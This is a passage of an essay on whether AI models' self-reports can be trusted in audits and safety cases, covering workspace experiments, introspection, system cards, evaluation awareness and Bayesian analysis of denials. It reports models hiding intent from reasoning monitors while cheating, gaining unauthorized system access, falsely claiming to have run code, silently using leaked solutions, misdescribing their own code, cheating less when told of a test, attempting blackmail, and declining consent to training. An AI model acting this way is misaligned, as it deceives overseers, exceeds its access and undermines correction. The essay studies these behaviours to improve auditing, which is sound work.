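Another proposal builds on conditioning. According to Dehaene and Naccache, people can learn without awareness that a signal predicts an event if the two overlap, but not if a second or two separates them. (The eyeblink experiment described earlier casts some doubt on the claim about overlap.) The equivalent test for Claude used a series of words in which the first determined the last. For example, if "violin" came first, "river" always came last. Preliminary results suggest that removing the J-space makes Claude worse at predicting the last word when other words separate it from the first, but not when the two are adjacent. Dehaene and Naccache also recommend a test with sequences such as AAAAB, where the last item breaks the immediate pattern but fits a longer one that people can learn only when they are conscious.

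Gurnee and colleagues also asked whether the J-space registers Claude's own errors. In one experiment, they told Claude not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied an unrelated sentence. The forbidden concept nearly always appeared in the J-space anyway. The word "damn" also appeared in 82 percent of trials, compared with 30 percent for the version of the model without post-training. "Damn" never appeared when they told Claude to think about the concept. This might be a simple form of the self-monitoring that anosognosic patients have lost, but the researchers acknowledge that "damn" may be a reaction to the instruction rather than to the failure.

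Dehaene and Naccache also stress the differences. Brain activity loops back and can sustain itself, while a transformer's activity passes through the layers once for each token. Claude has no body, no lasting memory of events and probably no sense of being the same self over time. It has no hemispheres either, although Dehaene and Naccache wonder whether a suitably divided model could have two J-spaces that sometimes disagree. The difference in memory probably matters most for self-reports. Human working memory fades within seconds, but a model can go back to any earlier part of the conversation, including a hint that it did not register at first.

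### Is the J-space really a workspace?

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who also wrote an invited commentary, separate three claims that the term "global workspace" could imply, though they don't object to the term. They think there is strong evidence for the weakest claim, that some of a model's representations are available for reasoning and report. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what effects it has. They see signs of such a stream but are not convinced, partly because nobody knows how information gets into the J-space. The strongest claim is that the stream connects specialized modules, as the traditional theory says. Anthropic's researchers agree that they haven't shown that Claude has such modules.

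Butlin and his colleagues also doubt that the J-space exactly matches the real workspace, if there is one. Because the lens works with tokens, it may count "Dog," "DOG" and the French "chien" separately but have no entry for "sheepdog." The number of active tokens is therefore a poor guide to how many ideas the workspace can hold.

An auditor should care whether there is a unified stream. If all reportable states depend on shared mechanisms, a model that reports one kind accurately has a better chance of reporting the others accurately. If each kind becomes reportable in its own way, accurate reports of one kind are little evidence about the rest. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues that training for one introspective task would probably produce components suited to that task rather than a general ability to introspect. The training results so far fit the second possibility better.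 Models that learned to report their routing did not become noticeably more honest, and those that learned to recognize one kind of quantization missed the others.

### Lesions, borrowed words and motives

Researchers can give a model an injury by disabling parts of it, which partly answers the objection that a model, unlike a patient, has neither an injury nor a normal state to compare it with. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), this reproduced the errors that stroke patients make when naming pictures. The main exception was saying a word that merely sounds like the right one, which the model did much less often. But lesioned models can also fail in ways that don't resemble a patient at all. One model in *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) asked for details about "your company", and another produced a string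 of single letters.

Normal self-report is harder to define for a model than for a patient. We know D.B. had lost something because other people can see the light. Comparing a model with an unaltered copy shows what a lesion changed, but nobody knows how much of its own processing an intact model should be able to report. If an intact model fails to report something, that may be a fault or simply how such systems work.

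Models also learn to talk about themselves differently from the way people do. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* compares pretraining to predicting the rest of a stranger's Reddit comment that breaks off after "When I try to examine my visual perception, I". Introspection would help little, because the "I" refers to the stranger. People borrow explanations from others too, as Nisbett and Wilson argued, but they learn to say "I" about states they are actually in. This argument is weaker for later training, in which models do learn from their own answers.

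A correct self-description may not come from looking inward either. In another of the essay's examples, a model writing lines for Spider-Man could have him praise justice in one scene and refuse the Green Goblin's offer in another, because it uses the same idea of the character in both. A model trained to take risks might likewise use one representation of "the assistant" both to make choices and to describe itself. This would hardly count as introspection, but the self-description might still be useful to an auditor. As long as the choices and the self-description depend on the same representation, changing it should change both.

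Motive is a more serious difference. The patients had no obvious reason to deceive anyone, but developers reward models for what they write, which can teach the models to conceal things. Šekrst cites work by Baker and colleagues in which a model trained too much against a monitor that read its reasoning learned to hide its intent while it kept cheating. We can usually assume that a patient's false explanation is sincere, but we need evidence before assuming the same of a model.

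### What is easier with a model

In other respects, models are much better subjects than patients. Gazzaniga and LeDoux couldn't have P.S. choose the shovel again without remembering the first time, but researchers can return a model to exactly the same state, change one thing and run it again. Hao and colleagues collected 45,000 samples, while the conditioning study by Bechara and colleagues depended on three people. Researchers can also change what a model is processing and then undo the change. Dehaene and Naccache say swapping mental contents in this way "remains a dream for neuroscientists."

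Ferrara points out that a model's reports about changes imposed from outside are only indirect evidence about its ordinary processing. Studies of brain damage have the same limitation, since a patient's failure after surgery may not show how an intact brain produces its explanations.

People who disagree about whether models are conscious can still agree that a hint changed an answer and that the explanation left it out. Butlin and his colleagues distinguish access consciousness, which means that information is available for reasoning and report, from phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience. They take the J-space as evidence of access consciousness, to the extent that it is a workspace, but remain highly uncertain about phenomenal consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache expect the apparent mystery of subjective experience to disappear once scientists understand access well enough.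 An auditor needs to know only about access, and so can avoid the hardest part of the blindsight debate, which is whether D.B. had some faint experience of the light.

The clinical cases show that information can guide a system's behavior without reaching its self-report, and that a sincere, fluent explanation can be false. They also supply test designs such as forced choice and exclusion instructions. But they can't be used to estimate how often models have gaps between behavior and self-report. Researchers studied these patients because they had such a gap, and even the rate of anosognosia after a stroke reflects which parts of the brain strokes tend to damage. A model's rate depends on its training and on the question it is asked, so auditors have to measure it in the model they are examining.

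## What a self-report can support in a safety case or an audit

Anthropic questions its models about themselves at length, but its main safety argument does not appear to rest on their answers. *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight main claims about harm from misaligned models, for example that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. None of them is that Claude denies having harmful goals. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities," the ability to get around the company's oversight without leaving signs. Many of the other claims depend on this one, because finding no misbehavior is reassuring only if the search would probably have found some.

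### How developers use what models say

Developers give more detail in the system cards they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, uses interviews mainly to assess the model's welfare. Mythos 5.1 described its circumstances in mildly positive terms, and its answers were highly consistent across interviews. But it most often raised the concern that its self-reports might not be valid, since it might answer positively only because of its training. These doubts are also self-reports, and training may have produced them just as easily.

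The assessment of the model's alignment relies much more on behavior. In an automated audit, two investigator models ran about 4,100 investigations, most with many conversations, and Anthropic scored the results on many measures. One is how well the model's descriptions of itself match its behavior. Another covers statements that suggest misalignment, such as a claim that it would do something harmful in a different scenario, so an admission can count against a model that has done nothing harmful.

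Anthropic also scores reasoning traces for "unfaithful thinking," which it defines as reasoning that would importantly surprise someone who had seen only the model's answers. This can catch a model that reasons one way and tells the user something else, but it doesn't measure what the hint experiments measured. If the loan model cited debt and omitted religion in both its trace and its answer, the trace wouldn't surprise someone who had seen only the answer.

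Anthropic doesn't rely on reasoning traces alone. Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that visible reasoning is becoming less dependable for overseeing the most advanced models.

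Anthropic found a difficult case when it examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly called the setting a simulation, but its actions were consistent with knowing it was on the real internet. The investigators tested whether it believed it was in a simulation by editing the transcript, which is a better check than rereading the reasoning.

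The system card also reports how often models disclose one influence on their ordinary work. Anthropic gave them coding tasks whose solutions they could find in the files, for example in a newer release of the same software. Mythos 5.1 used such a solution without telling the user 70.1 percent of the time. Anthropic calculated this rate both over all the tasks and over only those where the model found the solution. Whichever rate the 70.1 percent refers to, the model disclosed the source in at most about 30 percent of the cases where it found a solution in the files. The sample was small, but users would often want to know about this influence.

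Both the risk report and the system card include Claude's review of the assessment, but it is unclear how much this adds. Mythos 5.1 graded a transcript showing unacceptable behavior 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when Anthropic said Claude had written it than when Anthropic said another company's model had. The difference is small, but it is a reason not to count Claude's approval as an outside opinion.

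The next version followed on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes the new system card, which again covers automated interviews, activation readings and tests of the model's control over its reasoning. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remains low.

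### Recognizing a test without mentioning it

Anthropic's readings of activations now come partly from natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni, Ong and colleagues introduced in May 2026. A natural language autoencoder turns the activation at one token into an English description, then rebuilds the activation from that description. A description might be good enough for rebuilding the activation but still include false details, so one description is weak evidence by itself.

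For Mythos 5.1, a Claude-based investigator read transcripts alongside these descriptions and looked for places where the descriptions differed from what the model had written. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed them. In one transcript, a user relied heavily on the model during conversations that supposedly lasted many months. The model behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and suggesting that they turn to friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned an evaluation, but one description called the conversation a "reward-model scoring example." The model's visible reasoning included no question about whether the scenario was a roleplay or a test until much later, and then only briefly.

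In another transcript, the model wrote two strategies for a computer opponent in a game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively." It had no means of running code. The transcript is enough to refute this self-report, but the description at those words also included the statement that the model "never actually ran it in the session." If the description is right, the model represented its statement as false and made it anyway, which is the closest of the four explanations to lying.

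The investigator also found answers about the model's inner states that the model seemed to represent internally as rehearsed. That fits the worry Mythos 5.1 expressed in its interviews. Anthropic doesn't consider any of these findings a sign of significant misalignment. The findings can't show how common such gaps are, because monitoring had already flagged most of the transcripts as concerning and the activations came from an early version of the model.

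A model that recognizes a test doesn't always behave better. In some transcripts, the model apparently thought the environment was fake and that someone was testing whether it would refuse, and it complied anyway. So an auditor who knows only that a model recognized a test can't tell whether the result looks better or worse than it should.

Anthropic's system card, as quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), reports that 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 for test recognition, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. A score of 6 means a judge model decided that the readings connect the recognition to a concrete choice the audited model made. As cheema objects, the card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the recognition's effect on the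 model's behavior.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) shows how someone could estimate how much awareness of being tested affects a model's behavior. The experiment used a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But it measures how behavior changes when the model is told something different, which counting suspicious readings cannot do. The results are also consistent with the earlier J-space experiment, in which Claude attempted blackmail only after researchers had removed its representations of words like "fake."

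The same study shows why it is risky to let a model explain away evidence. Fable 5.2 rarely cheated on most of the other tasks. When a grading program flagged some of its solutions, peralice skimmed the model's descriptions of them and suspected that the program was faulty. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own code, giving slightly different numbers from the ones the code contained.

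A model's failure to mention being tested is therefore poor evidence that it believed the situation was real. Anthropic makes the same point in a July 2026 account of another audit. The case studies in that account came from transcripts where the model had not mentioned being tested, which Anthropic calls "far from enough" to rule out subtler recognition. The problem also affects interviews, because a series of questions about a model's hidden goals looks very much like a test.

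### How much a denial should change an estimate

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a certain influence affects a model, and the model denies it. Bayes' rule gives the new estimate:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(denial given influence) / P(denial given no influence)

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.111. The fraction on the right measures how much the denial changes the auditor's estimate. If the model denies real influences as often as imaginary ones, the fraction is 1 and the estimate does not change.

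Hao and colleagues inserted reasons into models' traces and found that Qwen3-8B disclosed extreme ones 1.0 percent of the time. Suppose the chance of an influence is 10 percent before the model denies it, and the model never admits to an influence that isn't there. A denial is then 0.99 times as likely when the influence is present as when it is absent. It lowers the chance of an influence only to about 9.9 percent, so it is almost no evidence against one.

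Qwen3-235B disclosed plausible reasons 70.9 percent of the time. Assuming it makes a false admission in 1 percent of cases without an influence, a denial is 0.291/0.99, or about 0.294, times as likely with an influence as without one. If the auditor starts with a 10 percent chance that an influence is present, a denial lowers it to about 3.2 percent. An admission is 0.709/0.01, or about 71, times as likely with an influence as without one, so it raises the chance from 10 to about 89 percent.

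These calculations treat every failure to disclose as a denial, although many of the models' answers just gave another reason. The false admission rates are also assumptions, because Hao and colleagues did not report how often the models would claim one of these reasons when nobody had inserted it. The table adds two cases from earlier experiments that did measure false admissions.

| Case | Real influences admitted | False admissions | Chance after a denial | Chance after an admission |
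|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, extreme reasons | 1.0% | 0% (assumed) | 9.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, extreme reasons | 17.9% | 1% (assumed) | 8.4% | 67% |
| Qwen3-235B, plausible reasons | 70.9% | 1% (assumed) | 3.2% | 89% |
| Underperforming models with an introspection adapter | 33.0% | 15.8% | 8.1% | 19% |
| Models told to look for hints | About 88% | 68% | 4.0% | 13% |

The 100 percent in the first row follows entirely from assuming no false admissions. If Qwen3-8B admitted to nonexistent influences 1 percent of the time, as often as it admits to real ones, an admission would not help the auditor detect an influence either.

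If a model rarely makes false admissions, an admission is strong evidence even if the model conceals most influences, but a denial is strong evidence only if it conceals very few. Suppose the model admits to an influence in 1 percent of cases where there is none. For a single denial to lower the probability of an influence from 10 percent to 1 percent, the model would have to disclose about 91 percent of real influences. Lowering it to 0.1 percent would take a disclosure rate of about 99.1 percent. A safety case about catastrophic harm might well need that higher rate, and none of the disclosure rates in the table come near it.

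The same rule applies when nobody asks the model whether it used a leaked answer. In Anthropic's tasks, Mythos 5.1 disclosed at most 30 percent of the coding solutions it took from leaked answers. If a model with that disclosure rate took 10 percent of its solutions from leaked answers, a solution whose final message disclosed nothing would still have at least a 7.2 percent chance of being one of them.

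### Asking again and asking about something else

Repeated denials from the same model are almost certainly not independent evidence. The same weights produce every answer, so whatever caused the first false denial will usually cause the others. If the denials were independent, ten of them, at the rates for Qwen3-235B's plausible reasons, would reduce a 10 percent chance that the influence is present to less than one in a million.

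If the 70.9 percent meant that the model always discloses some influences and never discloses the rest, the first denial would still reduce the chance of an influence to 3.2 percent, but the next nine would not reduce it further. Hao and colleagues' model is somewhere in between. Its disclosure rate for plausible reasons ranged from 16 percent on one question to 99 percent on another. At 16 percent, a denial leaves an 8.6 percent chance of an influence, and at 99 percent it leaves a 0.1 percent chance.

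Repeating a question mainly averages out the randomness in how the model picks its words. Rewording it can reveal more, as it did when researchers planted concepts in Qwen, but different wordings can still fail for the same reason. For example, no wording will reveal an influence that never reaches the part of the network that produces reports. So the high consistency of Mythos 5.1's welfare interviews shows that its answers are stable, but they would also be stable if the model had been trained to follow a script.

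Disclosure rates are just as hard to transfer from one influence to another. Qwen3-235B disclosed 70.9 percent of plausible reasons but only 17.9 percent of extreme ones, although the researchers had placed both in the same part of the trace and asked about them in the same words. An auditor who applied the first rate to extreme reasons would have concluded that a denial left a 3.2 percent chance that the influence was present, when the actual chance was 8.4 percent.

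Disclosure rates measured on planted influences probably tend to overstate how often a model would disclose the influences that matter in an audit. Auditors care most about influences that developers would consider unacceptable, and those are the ones a model is most likely to have learned not to mention. Planted influences also tend to be strong and easy to describe, such as a sentence in the prompt or a rule behind a hundred training examples. A model may find it much harder to report a slight preference it absorbed from millions of documents. A high disclosure rate on planted examples is therefore better treated as an upper limit until someone has tested influences closer to the one in question.

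### The rule in financial auditing

Financial auditors have long had to decide how much to trust what people tell them. Under AS 1105, *Audit Evidence*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard on evidence in audits of listed companies, auditors may question a company's staff. But the answers alone are not sufficient evidence to conclude that an internal control works, or to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion about a relevant claim in the accounts to an acceptably low level. For example, an auditor can ask a manager how much stock is in the warehouse, but she also needs other evidence, such as a count of the stock.

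The standard also ranks evidence: what the auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable than what she gets indirectly, and a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than one inside it. If two sources disagree, she has to do more work to resolve the conflict. By these principles, running the loan model on two versions of an application ranks well above asking the model whether religion matters. When the two disagree, the model's denial doesn't justify dismissing the difference in approvals.

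The rule seems to apply more strongly to models than to employees. An auditor can question a second employee who saw the same events and has different interests, but a second copy of a model has the same weights and tends to make the same mistakes. A manager also usually knows whether she signed a check, while it is much less certain that a model has access to what changed its answer. One advantage of auditing a model is that the auditor can repeat its decisions thousands of times, which isn't possible with an employee's decisions.

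AI auditing has no settled equivalent of this rule. Reuters reported that six developers agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December under a voluntary accord that the White House signed with AI companies in September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors could start work before the standards appear. It is not yet clear whether the standards will cover a model's statements about itself, but they could include the financial rule almost word for word.

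### What would justify relying on a report

The most useful evidence a developer could provide is a measured hit rate and false alarm rate for influences of the same kind as the one in dispute. For the loan model, researchers could train versions of it to favor applicants from certain regions or professions, confirm the effect by varying those facts, and then ask each version whether they affect its decisions. They would also need to ask about facts that have no effect. If a model made no false admissions in about 300 of these latter questions, researchers could be fairly confident that its false alarm rate was below 1 percent.

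Researchers need many different influences to measure the disclosure rate, because asking 300 times about one of them would mostly measure the rate for that one. If the model disclosed all of 33 independently chosen influences, they could be fairly confident that its true rate was above 91 percent, the level at which a denial lowers the chance that an influence is present from 10 percent to 1 percent. For the stricter target of 99.1 percent, they would need about 330. That would take many training runs, but it is feasible, since Shenoy and colleagues made hundreds of versions of Llama for their adapter. Anthropic already tests its assessments on model organisms, and its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview has a section on these exercises.

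Outside auditors who can only chat with a model can't train new versions of it, but they can plant influences in its input and measure how often it denies them. Those rates would be relevant when a model denies that a sentence in an application influenced its decision. They would provide little evidence about a goal the model acquired in training, so supporting a claim about hidden goals would require the developer's help or much deeper access.

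A counterfactual test on behavior is better than a self-report for any influence that an auditor can name and vary. The test can also check the report, since a model should stop admitting to an influence once researchers remove it. This check matters because developers update their models every few months, and an admission that was right by luck may become false after an update.

Readings of activations can support a self-report, but they are not fully independent evidence. Both the Jacobian lens and the model's reports could miss an influence that never enters the J-space. In that case, a lens reading that shows no influence would add little support to the model's denial. Natural language autoencoders may have a different weakness, because their descriptions are another model's interpretation. Both tools would be more useful in a safety case if researchers published how often each one misses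 planted influences and how often it shows influences that aren't there.

The auditor also needs to know how training shaped the model's descriptions of itself. If a developer rewarded a model for denying hidden goals regardless of whether it had any, the model would deny them either way. The fraction in Bayes' rule would then be close to 1, and the denial would be almost no evidence, however sincere and consistent it sounded. Training on measured influences could instead make the model's reports more informative. The transcript can't show which kind of training a model had, so only the developer can tell the auditor. Mythos 5.1 most consistently told Anthropic that it would not consent to training that shapes its self-reports. An auditor can want such training disclosed without judging whether that answer was sincere.

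### Using reports as leads

An auditor can still benefit from a self-report without relying on it. Asking takes little effort, and the model may mention an influence that the auditor would never have thought to vary. The automated search for biases in loan decisions tested only concepts that another model had proposed. The tested model's own account could add a concept missing from that list, which the researchers could then test in the usual way.

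A model's admissions can give an auditor good leads even if it conceals most of what influences it. If 100 of 1,000 possible influences are real, a model with Qwen3-235B's admission rate for extreme reasons and a 1 percent false admission rate would admit about 18 of the real ones and 9 of the others. An auditor who followed up those 27 admissions would find a real influence two times out of three, compared with one in ten if she picked at random. But 82 real influences would remain among the 973 that the model denied, so the denials would give her almost no reason to stop looking.

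Following up leads wastes time when many of them are false, as they were when researchers pushed the *AuditBench* models towards honesty. Whether a report is worth following up depends on how much work that would take. Running the loan model on a few thousand pairs of applications takes so little work that even a 13 percent chance of finding a bias would justify it, while spending a month on the model's activations might require better odds.

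The reply works less well for denials. When a model admits to an influence, the auditor investigates and finds out if the admission is false. A denial suggests that she doesn't need to investigate, so she may never find out if it is false. A sensible policy is to allow an admission as grounds for opening an investigation, but not to close one because of a denial unless the developer has measured how often the model denies real influences of that kind.
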